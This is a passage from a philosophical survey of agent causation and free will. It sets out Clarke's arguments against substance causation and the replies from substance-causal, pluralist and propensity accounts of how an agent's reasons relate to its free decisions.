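The uniformity argument starts from the assumption that at least some causes are events. If substances are causes too, causation works in two quite different ways. Suppose a ball's mass gives it the power to dent a wooden floor. If the cause of a dent is an event, the ball's having that mass at that time exerts the power, whereas if the cause is a substance, the ball itself exerts it. Clarke found it implausible that the same power would operate in both ways.

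According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clarke considered his reasons for rejecting substance causation "good, although not decisive". He had argued that if determinism would rule out moral responsibility, only an integrated agent-causal account could describe free will adequately. If such an account describes something impossible, nobody could have free will. His reasons for rejecting substance causation therefore led him to conclude that, on this assumption about responsibility, it is doubtful whether free will is possible.

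The timing and probability arguments both rely on the fact that substances do not occur, so anyone who denies that a cause has to occur can resist both. The uniformity argument does not rely on this fact, but it counts only against the view that substances and events are both causes and that each causes things without the other.

### Substances as the only causes

For most of the history of philosophy, it was normal to think of things as causes. Pasnau (2024) investigates how events replaced them, and quotes James Van Cleve's remark that philosophers in Reid's day took agent causation for granted and thought event causation an innovation of "doubtful intelligibility". Several scholars credit Hume with the change, and William Rowe pointed to the influence of the new physics. By the late twentieth century, even most defenders of agent causation accepted that events do all the causing outside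 human action. They treated human action as an exception to how the rest of nature works, and many critics thought this a prime example of what P. F. Strawson had called "obscure and panicky metaphysics".

E. J. Lowe, Richard Swinburne, and Jacobs and O'Connor need no exception, because they hold that all causation is fundamentally causation by substances. O'Connor once held instead that only free actions involve agent causation and that events cause the rest, as Clarke points out in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*.

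Philosophers who hold this view often start from causal powers. *Causal powers* (2007), a dissertation, gives the example of electrons, which repel one another because they are negatively charged. The electron has the power to repel and the charge does not, so it is natural to conclude that the electron does the repelling. But one can believe in powers without accepting this conclusion. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum also treat powers as basic, yet they say that properties do the causing.

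Lowe explained how statements about events can be true if only substances are fundamentally causes. He used "acting" broadly, so that anything that undergoes a change acts. In slightly simplified form, his proposal is:

One event caused another if and only if each event was a substance's acting in a certain way, and the substance in the first event, by acting as it did, caused the substance in the second to act as it did.

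According to Lowe, for example, a ball's swinging into a wall caused the wall's falling because the ball, by swinging into the wall, caused the wall to fall. Most philosophers explain it the other way around. They say the ball caused the wall to fall because its swinging into the wall caused the wall's falling.

His proposal also suggests an answer to the timing argument. The ball swung into the wall at noon, so its swinging explains why the wall fell then, although the ball is the cause. Clarke would ask why we should not call the swinging the cause. Whittle (2016), in *A Defense of Substance Causation*, argued that opponents of substance causation bear the burden of proof. Martinez quotes her reply to Clarke, which is that when we say an effect occurred in virtue of the laws of nature, we do not mean that the laws caused it. Similarly, a substance may cause something in virtue of having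 a property at a certain time, even though its having that property is not the cause.

Martinez suggests that we might understand "in virtue of" here as grounding, in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, but Socrates does not cause it to exist. Pereboom replies to Clarke differently, arguing that we can at least conceive of an agent causing something without doing so by means of any causally relevant property, and that substance causation must therefore differ from event causation.

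Whittle's reply shows that a defender of substance causation need not concede Clarke's point, but it does not show that her description is better than his. The reply also works better for the ball than for Leo. The ball was doing something at noon that it had not done before, whereas Leo's power to decide had been present all morning. To explain why he decided at noon, we need something he did or underwent then, and the obvious candidate is his exercise of that power.

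The powers theory also offers an answer to the probability argument. For Jacobs and O'Connor, a probability measures the strength of a propensity, and a persisting thing can have a propensity. A radium atom may sit undisturbed for a thousand years before it decays, and throughout that time it has a certain chance of decaying within the next hour, without anything having to happen to it to give it that chance. Events can change what a substance is likely to do, as when Leo's friend telephones, but the propensity they change belongs to the substance. Clarke could respond that the atom's *having an unstable nucleus* accounts for its chance of decaying, and that this is a state of the atom, not the atom itself. That is the same move he makes in the timing argument, so the probability argument adds little if the timing argument fails.

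The uniformity argument does not apply if every cause is a substance. Clarke had rejected this possibility because he thought at least some causes must be events. Lowe can accept statements such as "the explosion caused the fire", since he claims only that they are true because of what substances do.

Suppose Leo's recognising his friend's trust caused him to decide to tell the truth. On Lowe's analysis, this means that Leo, by recognising his friend's trust, caused himself to decide. Lowe therefore has one fact where Clarke had two, and needs no law to keep the agent and his reasons together. But an event-causal libertarian already believes that Leo's recognising a reason caused his decision, so she could accept Lowe's analysis of that claim and become an agent-causal theorist without changing her mind about anything that happens when people decide.

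Lowe himself did not defend free will this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the noncausal theorists, who hold that free actions need not have causes. So a philosopher can believe that substances cause everything that has a cause without believing that Leo causes his free decisions.

### Substances and events as equal causes

Maria Alvarez and John Hyman defended a different view, causal pluralism, in 1998, and Erasmus Mayr, Helen Steward and Hyman developed it in later books. It holds that several kinds of things, including substances and events, are causes, and that none is more fundamental than the rest. Hyman suggested, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that each side in the dispute over substances and events is "seeing one side of a symmetric relation". Hyman used "agent" for anything that can cause change, so a human being, a wasp and a bar of soap are all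 agents.

According to the encyclopedia article, the two kinds of cause depend on each other. An event causes something only when the substance that undergoes it causes that thing, and a substance causes something only when a change in it does. For example, water dissolves a lump of sugar only if some change in the water, such as its touching the lump, causes the sugar to dissolve, and that change causes the sugar to dissolve only if the water does.

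Pluralists can answer all of Clarke's arguments by appealing to this dependence. Every case of causation involves both a substance and an event. The event gives the effect its date and alters its probability beforehand, so the substance does not have to do either by occurring. Causation also works the same way in every case. Clarke could still object that each case contains two relations where one would do. A pluralist will reply that only a substance can have a power, and that it can exercise the power only by changing, so we need both the substance and the event to describe what happened.

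The water and the change in it can both cause a lump of sugar to dissolve without giving the effect more causes than it needs, because they cannot act separately. A death does have more causes than it needs when each member of a firing squad fires a fatal shot, since each shot would have killed the victim without the others. It would be strange if every dissolving lump of sugar were like this, but that does not follow from counting both the water and the change in it as causes.

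The dependence also helps Clarke. Jacobs and O'Connor found it mysterious that a law should tie the agent to his reasons, given that the two are separate causes. If pluralism is true, Leo's recognising his friend's trust causes his decision only if Leo causes it, for the same reason that the contact between water and sugar dissolves the sugar only if the water does. Leo and his reason can then both cause the whole decision, and we need no law that applies only to free agents. Steward and T. J. Mawson both allow events this sort of causal role in free action, alongside the agent.

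However, pluralism does not provide everything that Clarke's laws did. It implies that when Leo causes a decision, some change in him causes it too, but this change might be a random flicker in his brain rather than his recognising a reason. Clarke can rule this out by adding his view that an event is an action only if suitable mental states help to cause it. Pluralism also leaves open which of Leo's reasons took effect. And because the dependence runs both ways, pluralism cannot supply the one-way explanation that Jacobs and O'Connor wanted, from the agent's reasons to his causing the decision.

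A more serious difficulty concerns people who are not free. Clarke held that the man with an irresistible craving for morphine acts without being an agent cause. A pluralist cannot say this, because the craving causes the man to take the dose only if he also causes that action. People in a deterministic world would also be causes of what they do. Pluralism makes agent causation easier to believe in by giving it to everyone, but Clarke added the agent as a cause to give free people a power that these others lack.

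### What distinguishes Leo from an electron

If every substance is a cause, an undetermined electron is a cause in the same sense as Leo, so we can no longer explain his freedom by saying that he, and not just an event in him, caused his decision. *Substance causation, agent causation and time* (Pruss 2013) makes a similar point about Aristotelians, who think that all causation is fundamentally causation by substances. They should readily agree that people cause their free actions, since people are substances. But this alone does not solve the problems about free will that agent-causal theorists usually want agent causation to solve.

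Defenders of these theories can answer that Leo and the electron have different powers. On the powers view, as Martinez explains it, a power is partly defined by what it is a power to do. Charge is directed at repelling other particles, whereas an agent-causal power is directed at causing actions. This difference is real, but it does not show that having the power to cause actions gives an agent control over them. We still need to know what Leo can do that an electron cannot, apart from producing a different kind of effect.

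Steward looks for the answer in agency. In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) agrees that substances could cause things in a deterministic world and says she never meant to derive incompatibilism from the idea of substance causation. On her account, we think of an agent as something that can move its body, has a point of view, has at least simple mental states such as wanting and trying, and settles some matters about how its body moves. An agent settles these matters only if its movements are not just the inevitable result of what went before. The first three features already exclude the electron, and many animals have all four.

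Clarke objected that "settle" also has meanings that a compatibilist can accept. Steward concedes that language is "horribly slippery" here, and that one of her attempts to isolate the incompatibilist meaning fails. But she thinks evidence from developmental psychology about how infants come to understand the movements of animals suggests that we do conceive of agents as settling matters in her sense. This evidence bears on what people believe about agents, and children might grow up believing that animals settle what they do even in a world where earlier events determine every movement.

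Steward also tries to explain how a whole animal could make a difference to its parts. She accepts that what an animal does is realised in the activity of its neurons and other parts. But for an animal to dance, many neurons in different regions of its brain must fire together at the right moments. If we mention only the neurons' earlier states, this coordination looks like a vast coincidence. We can explain it by saying that the animal was trying to dance. An event-causal theorist can accept this explanation, though, because the animal's trying to dance is an event. Steward therefore needs the further claim that the animal's trying is an exercise of a power that belongs to the animal itself. She thinks this exercise must also be undetermined.

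Biologists have begun to work on the same problem. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, Potter (2025) counts something as an agent if it can choose and control what it does in light of its own aims or reasons. He uses evidence from thermodynamics and systems biology to set out eight criteria, and argues that a natural system that met them all would have a non-mysterious form of agent causation. He also treats agency as a matter of degree. For example, someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed a family has less control over the situation than someone who steals it for fun.

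Potter's approach plausibly answers the worry about electrons, since electrons have no purposes. But by agent causation he means a large-scale causal power through which an organism is the source of its own actions. He is arguing against scientists and philosophers who think that physics or brain chemistry leaves organisms no causal role. Someone who rejects that view can still hold that the causes of an action are large-scale *events* in the organism, such as its recognising food. So Potter could be right about organisms even if Clarke's three arguments about substances are also right.

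*Quantum Action and Substance Causation* (Breidenbach and Sadasivan 2025) discusses attempts to use quantum mechanics to defend an account of substance causation that goes back to Aristotle and Aquinas. Philosophers who treat substances, or persisting things, as causes remain a minority, and Pasnau writes that they have to oppose mainstream research on causation.

### Whether experience can settle the matter

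Some philosophers have tried to show that agents are fundamental causes by describing what it is like to act. O'Connor wrote in 1995 that it ordinarily seems to him that he produces his decision in view of his reasons, not that those reasons cause him to act. Martine Nida-Rümelin has added that we should hesitate to accept a theory on which we are always wrong in how we experience ourselves.

Clarke replies that even if experience does not present our actions as caused by events, it may not present them as uncaused by events either. The Sun causes sunburn, but that does not rule out its radiation causing sunburn too. Likewise, Leo may be right that he is causing his decision even if his causing it consists in his reasons' causing it. His experience would support fundamental agent causation only if it showed him that his causing the decision does not consist in anything else, and it is hard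 to see how it could.

Clarke argues more generally in his 2019 paper that if all substances are fundamental causes, a philosopher should be able to argue for this by asking what a theory of events leaves out when water dissolves sugar. He calls this a "disappearing solvent" objection, after the disappearing agent. If other substances are *not* fundamental causes, a philosopher who thinks people are has to overcome a strong presumption that they are not. In both cases, agent-causal theorists have to rely on the theory of causation to establish much of what they had hoped to establish by thinking about action.

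### Martinez's proposal about events

If Leo's freedom depends on his having a special power, it may not matter whether we call the cause of his decision a substance or an event. Martinez defended this idea in a 2023 paper in *Synthese*, which is also a chapter of his thesis. He calls his view Causal Pluralism. Unlike Hyman, who held that substances and events are both fundamental causes, Martinez takes no position on which are fundamental and argues that people could be free either way.

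Martinez starts from Jaegwon Kim's theory of events, on which an event is a substance's having a certain property at a certain time. A tree's falling at midnight is the tree's having the property of falling at midnight. Agent-causal theorists think that Leo exercises an agent-causal power whenever he decides freely. His exercising it at noon therefore counts as an event on Kim's theory. We can then describe the cause of his decision in two ways:

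1. The cause is Leo's exercising his agent-causal power at noon.
2. The cause is Leo, in virtue of his exercising his agent-causal power at noon.

The first description names an event and the second names a substance. Martinez grants that Whittle may have shown that the two are not equivalent. He then asks whether the difference could affect whether Leo is free, as determinism or the lack of an alternative might. Someone could have good reasons unrelated to freedom to prefer one description. For example, a philosopher who thinks that causation consists in one event's depending on another will choose the first, but that does not show that free will *requires* events to be causes.

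Event-causal libertarians do not usually mention the event in the first description. They say that Leo's recognising a reason caused his decision, and for Martinez that would leave out the power that makes Leo an agent cause. Martinez's version still includes Leo as an irreducible agent with a power of his own. It also avoids Clarke's arguments if the cause is an event, since Leo's exercising his power occurs at noon and can affect the probability of what follows. The proposal does not depend on Kim's theory in particular. Chisholm later came to think that an event is a substance's having a property and does not also include a time, and Martinez can adapt his proposal to this theory by dropping the time.

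An agent-causal theorist might answer Martinez by appealing to origination. Leo's exercise of his power is an event and may have earlier causes, but agent-causal theorists hold that Leo himself cannot be an effect.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this. Clarke seems to assume that substances cannot be effects, perhaps because they do not occur at times. But anyone who believes in agent causation already accepts that a cause need not occur at a time, and needs a further reason to say that an effect must. It does not seem absurd to say that Leo's parents caused *him* at the moment he came into existence. If so, he has causes, just as his exercise of his power might.

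Even if a substance cannot be an effect, origination may not require a substance as the cause. A libertarian who accepts Martinez's first description can add that nothing determines Leo's exercising his power, or even that nothing causes it. The decision would then start with something Leo does at noon, which no earlier event made inevitable. An opponent has to explain why the decision would start more fully with Leo if the cause were Leo himself rather than his exercising the power.

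## Since 2004: other ways to fit reasons into causation by the agent

After criticising Clarke, O'Connor and Churchill sketched another account, which O'Connor developed in 2009. On this account, Leo's reasons change how strongly he tends to cause his decision, but they do not cause the decision or cause him to cause it. Other philosophers have suggested that Leo's reasons are powers he can exercise, that acting for a purpose is a basic relation, or that nobody can analyse what it is to act on a reason.

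### How reasons change a propensity

O'Connor still holds that a decision is the agent's causing of an intention. As Jacobs and O'Connor explain the newer proposal, Leo has one lasting power to form intentions, but how strongly he tends to form a particular intention changes from moment to moment. His motives act on the power by giving him a new tendency or changing the strength of an existing one, but no event then makes him use the power. O'Connor called the power a "structured propensity towards a class of effects" (quoted in Buckareff's *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, 2011). At any time, each intention Leo could form has a definite probability, greater than 0 and less than 1.

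To apply this to the earlier figures, suppose Leo's friend has just asked about the camera. Each row below gives the chances for the next minute if nothing else comes to Leo's mind.

| What Leo has in mind | He forms an intention to tell the truth | He forms an intention to lie | He stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of the camera | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The cost, and the repair shop | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
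| The cost, the repair shop, and his friend's trust | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

At first Leo sees no reason to tell the truth, so he has no tendency to decide to tell it. Remembering the repair shop gives him that tendency, and remembering his friend's trust makes it much stronger.

This account has the order of explanation that Jacobs and O'Connor could not find in Clarke's. Leo's reasons first change his propensity, and then he causes an intention. We can explain why he caused an intention to tell the truth by saying that he knew his friend trusted him, which made him much more likely to cause it. The account is also consistent with O'Connor's argument that nothing can trigger an agent's causing of an intention, because the motives act on Leo's power without triggering it.

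Jacobs and O'Connor admit that this account treats reasons much like a view on which all probabilistic causes bring about only the probabilities of their effects. They reject that general view because it makes undetermined events utterly mysterious. O'Connor avoids this problem by applying the idea only to reasons. Leo's reasons cause his intention to have a probability of 0.7, and Leo himself causes the intention.

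Like event-causal theories, the account does not explain why Leo told the truth *rather than* lying. O'Connor is still working on explanations of this kind. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists "Probabilistic Explanation of Free Action", for a volume in honour of Alfred Mele, as in progress or scheduled.

### Acting on a reason and acting for a reason

O'Connor distinguishes two relations that most philosophers treat as one. In Martinez's statement of the conditions, Leo acts *on* a reason if and only if:

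1. the reason raises the objective probability that he will perform a certain action; and
2. he performs that action.

He need not be aware of the reason. To act *for* a reason takes more. Leo does so if and only if:

1. he acts on the reason;
2. he is conscious of it;
3. he causes an intention to act for the sake of a certain goal, which the reason promotes; and
4. none of his other reasons promotes that goal.

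Suppose Leo forms an intention to tell the truth for the sake of keeping his friend's trust. His fear of the repair shop had raised the probability that he would tell the truth from 0 to 0.2, and his friend's trust had raised it from 0.2 to 0.7. So he acted on both reasons, but for only the second, because his intention did not include the goal of avoiding exposure.

The condition about other reasons is there because the goal has to identify a single reason. Leo might want to keep his friend's trust both because he is fond of him and because the friend often lends him things. An intention to keep the friend's trust serves both motives equally, so it does not show which one moved him. By O'Connor's conditions, Leo would then act on both motives without acting for either of them.

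These conditions improve on the ones O'Connor gave in 1995. Sam met those earlier conditions when he opened the window, even though his desire for fresh air had no influence on him. A desire with no influence doesn't raise the probability of anything, so under the newer conditions Sam cannot act on it or for it, whatever he intends.

### One chance in ten thousand

O'Connor and Churchill wrote that either relation helps to explain a decision. If they are right, we can explain what someone did by citing any reason he acted on, including one he was not conscious of. Martinez tests this claim with new numbers for Juan's donation. Juan's wish to relieve suffering raises the probability that he will give from 0 to 0.8. His wish to impress Isabel raises it from 0.8 to 0.8001, although he completely disowns this motive. O'Connor's conditions imply that if Juan gives, he acts on both reasons. Martinez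 objects that we should at least allow that the wish to impress Isabel may not have motivated him at all.

If we could replay Juan's decision 10,000 times, we should expect him to give about 8,001 times if he had both motives and about 8,000 times if he had only compassion. Vanity would add about one donation, yet O'Connor's condition implies that he acts on vanity in all 8,001.

O'Connor could reply that reasons can motivate to different degrees, and that vanity motivated Juan very slightly. This makes the result easier to accept, but it implies that Juan could never give purely out of compassion while vanity had any pull on him. It also implies that each motive contributes exactly the same amount every time he gives, whereas we ordinarily think that a person with mixed motives can act from one of them today and the other tomorrow.

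The condition can also exclude a reason that someone did act on. Suppose Leo is so frightened of the repair shop that he has a 0.9 probability of owning up. He then remembers that his friend trusts him, which calms him, and the probability falls to 0.7. If he now owns up because of his friend's trust, O'Connor's condition implies that he did not act on that reason, since remembering it made him less likely to own up.

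In both cases, the trouble comes from measuring a reason by its effect on the total probability of an action. Jacobs and O'Connor suggest avoiding this by describing actions more finely, so that two reasons for the same action can also favour different actions and give the agent different powers. Juan's compassion would give him a power to donate *in order to relieve suffering*, and his vanity a power to donate *in order to impress Isabel*. We could assign these powers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.0001. If Juan donates in order to relieve suffering, his vanity did not make him any more likely to do *that*, so he did not act on it. Likewise, remembering his friend's trust makes Leo more likely to own up for the sake of that trust, even if it makes him less likely to own up overall.

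This is the best version of the proposal, but because it includes the agent's reason in the description of what she does, it covers only the reasons that enter into her intention. Someone who decides for a dozen reasons but has only two of them in mind would again count as acting on only two. O'Connor had defined acting on a reason partly to include reasons the agent is unaware of, and the finer descriptions seem to leave them out.

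Martinez considers whether O'Connor should instead rely on acting for a reason. He objects, as Clarke did with his example of lightning, that the content of an intention cannot explain why the agent caused it. This objection is weaker against the newer account than against the old one. On the newer account, the trust of Leo's friend made Leo more likely to form the intention, and so helps to explain why he formed it. The content of the intention only has to show which reason he acted for, among those that influenced him.

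### Whether changing a propensity is a way of causing

O'Connor may seem to have accepted nondeterministic causation by reasons under another name. We cannot settle whether he has by counting how often people decide to tell the truth or lie, because he expects the same proportion of each as Clarke and event-causal libertarians do.

An electromagnet is a coil of wire that attracts iron while a current flows through it, and a stronger current makes it pull harder. The current gives the coil the power to lift a nail, and most people would also call the current a cause of the nail's rising. If Leo's motives strengthen his power to form an intention as the current strengthens the coil's pull, it is natural to call them causes of his intention too.

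O'Connor can point out that an electromagnet must lift a nail that is close enough, whereas Leo might not form the intention. But Leo's motives could still be causes, because a nondeterministic cause might not have produced its effect either.

The accounts still differ when we compare the world in which Leo tells the truth with the world in which he lies. On an event-causal view, his recognising his friend's trust causes a decision in the first world but not in the second. Clarke agrees, but adds Leo as a further cause in both. On O'Connor's account, Leo's reasons have the same effect in both worlds, which is to give him a propensity of 0.7 to tell the truth and 0.3 to lie. The difference between the worlds then depends entirely on what Leo does.

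A libertarian may welcome this, because it leaves Leo to determine which way the decision goes. But it makes Davidson's question about the difference between having a reason and acting on it harder to answer. On O'Connor's account, the friend's trust had the same influence on Leo when he lied as when he told the truth. So the reason's influence cannot be the difference, which must lie in the action Leo performed or the intention he formed, as O'Connor had held in 1995. The newer account adds that the reason must have influenced Leo beforehand.

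### Whether Leo exercises the power or his states do

Buckareff accepts that people have powers and argues that O'Connor's account still gives the agent herself nothing to cause. He relies on a theory of causation that John Heil and C. B. Martin developed, on which things produce effects when their powers operate together as partners. A ball's roundness makes it roll on a hard floor and leave a hollow in a soft cushion, because the floor and the cushion have different powers. Applied to Leo, Buckareff's argument is:

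1. Leo can cause an intention only in virtue of having certain powers.
2. If so, his acquiring the intention is the outcome of those powers operating together.
3. So his acquiring the intention is the outcome of his powers operating together, and Leo as a substance does not produce it.

On Buckareff's view, the partners are Leo's motives and the propensity that O'Connor calls agent-causal power. To defend the second step, Buckareff supposes that Leo and the operation of his powers both produce the intention. The intention would then have more causes than it needs, and each could have produced it without the other. But Leo cannot produce anything without his powers, so Buckareff concludes that the powers alone produce the intention.

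This conclusion follows only if Leo and the operation of his powers are two separate producers of the intention. O'Connor can reply that they are not, because for Leo's power to operate just is for Leo to produce an intention. Buckareff expects a reply of this sort and quotes Martin's point that an object has a given effect only because of some of its properties. A ball, for example, rolls because it is round, not because it is red. This is true, but it does not follow that the roundness, rather than the ball, does the rolling. Buckareff asks agent-causal theorists to explain how an object can produce something without giving an account that is really about its properties. They can fairly ask him why an account of an object's properties is not also an account of the object.

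O'Connor has another reason to reject the second step. On his view, Leo's motives make Leo's power stronger or weaker, as the current does to the coil. They are not partners that must operate alongside that power when Leo decides, in the way that the nail is the coil's partner. Some powers may need no partner. A radium atom can decay without anything triggering it, so a theory that explains every effect by powers acting together seems to leave out some of the undetermined events that libertarians care about.

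O'Connor also answered Clarke's uniformity argument by suggesting that powers might have in common only that each adds to what a thing can do. Buckareff sides with Clarke and says we need a good reason to believe in two such different kinds of cause, though he grants that nobody can settle the question conclusively by reflection alone.

If Buckareff is right, O'Connor's account still differs from the simplest event-causal view, on which Leo's reasons alone cause his decision, because Leo would have a special power to form intentions. That power and his motives would together produce the intention, much as Leo and his motives do on Clarke's account, but Leo would not be an additional cause.

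### Reasons as powers of the agent

Powers have become popular again in theories of free will. In *Free Will and Agential Powers*, Clarke and Reed think there is good reason for this, since many theories that never mention powers still depend on them. But philosophers who believe in powers disagree about where reasons belong. Jacobs and O'Connor argue that two versions of the same general theory of powers lead to importantly different accounts of what an agent does when she acts freely.

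They explain O'Connor's proposal by saying that to have a reason is to have a certain kind of power, and that reasons are partly powers to act on the agent's power to form intentions. Martinez draws on their paper, O'Connor's later work and a book by Hyman to reconstruct another account, on which a reason is a power to do something in particular. Leo has a general power of choice, and each of his reasons gives him a specific power to choose one thing or another on this occasion. Without a reason, he has nothing to choose. Martinez compares the general power to a gun and the reasons to its ammunition.

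What a reason does then depends on what kind of power it is. Salt's solubility is a passive power, which operates only when the salt meets something such as water. A massive body's power to attract other bodies operates constantly. A radioactive atom's power to decay is spontaneous, which means that it needs nothing to set it off but does not operate constantly. Martinez thinks Hyman treats reasons as passive powers and O'Connor probably treats them as spontaneous ones. If they are spontaneous, Leo can exercise one without anything making him do so.

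The account seems to need a way to tell apart two reasons for the same action, since philosophers usually identify a power by what it is a power to do. Martinez again appeals to intentions. The trust of Leo's friend gives Leo a power to form an intention to tell the truth for the sake of that trust, and his fear gives him a power to form a different intention. Jacobs and O'Connor similarly hold that two distinct reasons must be able to lead to somewhat different actions in at least some circumstances. For example, Leo's fear might lead him to ask the repair shop to keep quiet, but his regard for his friend would not.

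Understood this way, the account easily handles Juan's tiny vain motive. He has a very weak power to give in order to impress Isabel, and he can leave it unexercised. The account also gives him some control over which reason he acts on. Martinez suggests that an agent controls this by choosing which intention to cause, just as she controls her general power by choosing what to cause. She does not first need to cause one of her reasons to take effect, so there is no regress.

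Martinez objects that a reason is supposed to move us, and we act in the light of it, while a power to do something need not be like that. If Leo has a key to his friend's house, he has the power to let himself in, but having the key is not his reason for going in. The account explains how Leo *could* tell the truth for the sake of his friend's trust, but not yet how that trust moved him to do so. Giving the power a strength of 0.5 specifies how likely he was to use it, but Martinez doubts that this is enough.

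Pink (2019) suggests, more radically, that the power to decide is not causal. He describes freedom as a power to determine for ourselves what we do, and questions the common assumption that every power is a power to cause something. If he is right, we need not ask how two causes fit together, because neither the agent nor her reasons have to be causes. Jacobs and O'Connor, responding to earlier work by Pink and others, say they do not understand what a noncausal power would be. They would prefer these philosophers to say plainly that nothing causes a free choice and that the agent controls it because it is hers, which they think is clearly false.

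### Purpose as a basic relation

In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), Scott Sehon offers an account of reasons that does not mention powers. He holds that we explain what someone does by citing the state of affairs towards which she was directing her behaviour. If Leo told the truth in order to keep his friend's trust, then he directed what he said towards keeping it. For Sehon this is a basic fact that we cannot analyse in terms of causes or anything else.

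Sehon uses this idea to explain both what makes an event an action and what makes it an action for a reason. Martinez keeps Sehon's account of reasons but uses agent causation to explain what makes an event an action. Leo's decision is then an action because he causes it, and his reason is the goal he directs it towards. Because the account requires only the agent as a cause, it avoids the problem of joining two causes. It allows Leo's desires to be causes too, but that is not what makes an explanation by purpose true.

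If the relation is basic, we need some way to tell when it holds. Sehon says we should look for the account of a person that makes her as rational as possible. His two principles are that we should expect people to act in ways that suit their goals, and to have goals worth having, given their circumstances and what they believe and want. If Isabel switches on a coffee maker, we might suppose that she wants coffee, or that she is sending a message to aliens on Mars. Since she is tired, has work to finish, and does not believe in aliens, we should conclude that she wants coffee.

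Martinez argues that Sehon has not connected these principles with the basic relation. If directing an action towards a goal is a fact of its own kind, it is unclear why it should always fit our most rational picture of the agent. There could be creatures who act for purposes that make no sense of what they do. But if having a purpose *consists in* fitting that picture, the relation is not basic.

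Sehon holds that when the considerations favour two explanations equally, there is no fact about which one is true. He therefore can't treat the principles only as evidence about people's purposes. That view would be more plausible, but it would mean that in such cases we can't find out which explanation is true, not that there is no fact to find.

This matters in the cases that worried Davidson. Suppose Leo owns up, and it would be equally rational for him to do so to keep his friend's trust or to avoid exposure. If nothing else he says or does favours one explanation, Sehon would have to say that it is indeterminate which reason he acted on. Davidson thought that a person in such a case could be plainly mistaken about his own motive. With the man who poisons Charles, we also risk preferring mercy as the explanation because it is the worthier goal. Sehon can reply that we should consider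 everything else the poisoner does, such as whether he chose a painless poison and whether he has been counting on an inheritance. This reply explains how to find out the poisoner's motive, but not what that motive consists in.

Treating purpose as basic explains why we can often understand an action without knowing anything about its causes, but it does not explain how a desire that Leo already had could influence his decision. Sehon may not think it needs to, since for him a reason-explanation cites the goal and not the desire. Martinez readily accepts causation as basic, but he does not understand purpose as a basic part of the world well enough to judge the view.

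### Taking "acting on a reason" as basic

Martinez ends by suggesting, by elimination, that agent-causal theorists may have to treat acting on a reason as something they cannot analyse. Of the other accounts, he thinks the powers account is the most likely to succeed, but he has little confidence in it. He also notes that Boghossian and others have argued that every attempt to say what acting on a reason consists in will fail.

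He thinks this position is more modest than Sehon's, because it does not add a new kind of relation to the world in order to explain action. He claims only that explanations such as "he told the truth because his friend trusts him" cannot be analyzed. But the two positions are closer than this suggests. A world in which Leo acts on his friend's trust must differ somehow from one in which he acts on his fear. If the difference does not lie in causes, probabilities or the content of his intention, it is a further fact about Leo, whether or not we call it a relation.

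Agent-causal theorists are used to defending basic facts. Jacobs and O'Connor remark that if we take something as basic, we can be sure that our theory includes it and not a weaker substitute. They say this about the agent causing her intention. Martinez could say it about acting on a reason, which people were confident they did long before anyone had a theory of it.

However, we still need to know how this basic fact is related to a reason's influence on the agent. Sam's desire for fresh air, for example, has no effect on what he sets out to do. If he can still act on this desire, then a reason can explain an action without affecting it, and the objection to O'Connor's 1995 conditions applies again. If he cannot, then a reason must have some influence on an agent for him to act on it, and we need to know why. Martinez could say that this is just how things are, but Jacobs and O'Connor objected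 to that sort of answer when Clarke used a law to tie an agent to her reasons.

Davidson could at least explain why fresh air was not Sam's reason for opening the window. But he never solved the problem of deviant causation, so he too left part of acting on a reason unanalysed.
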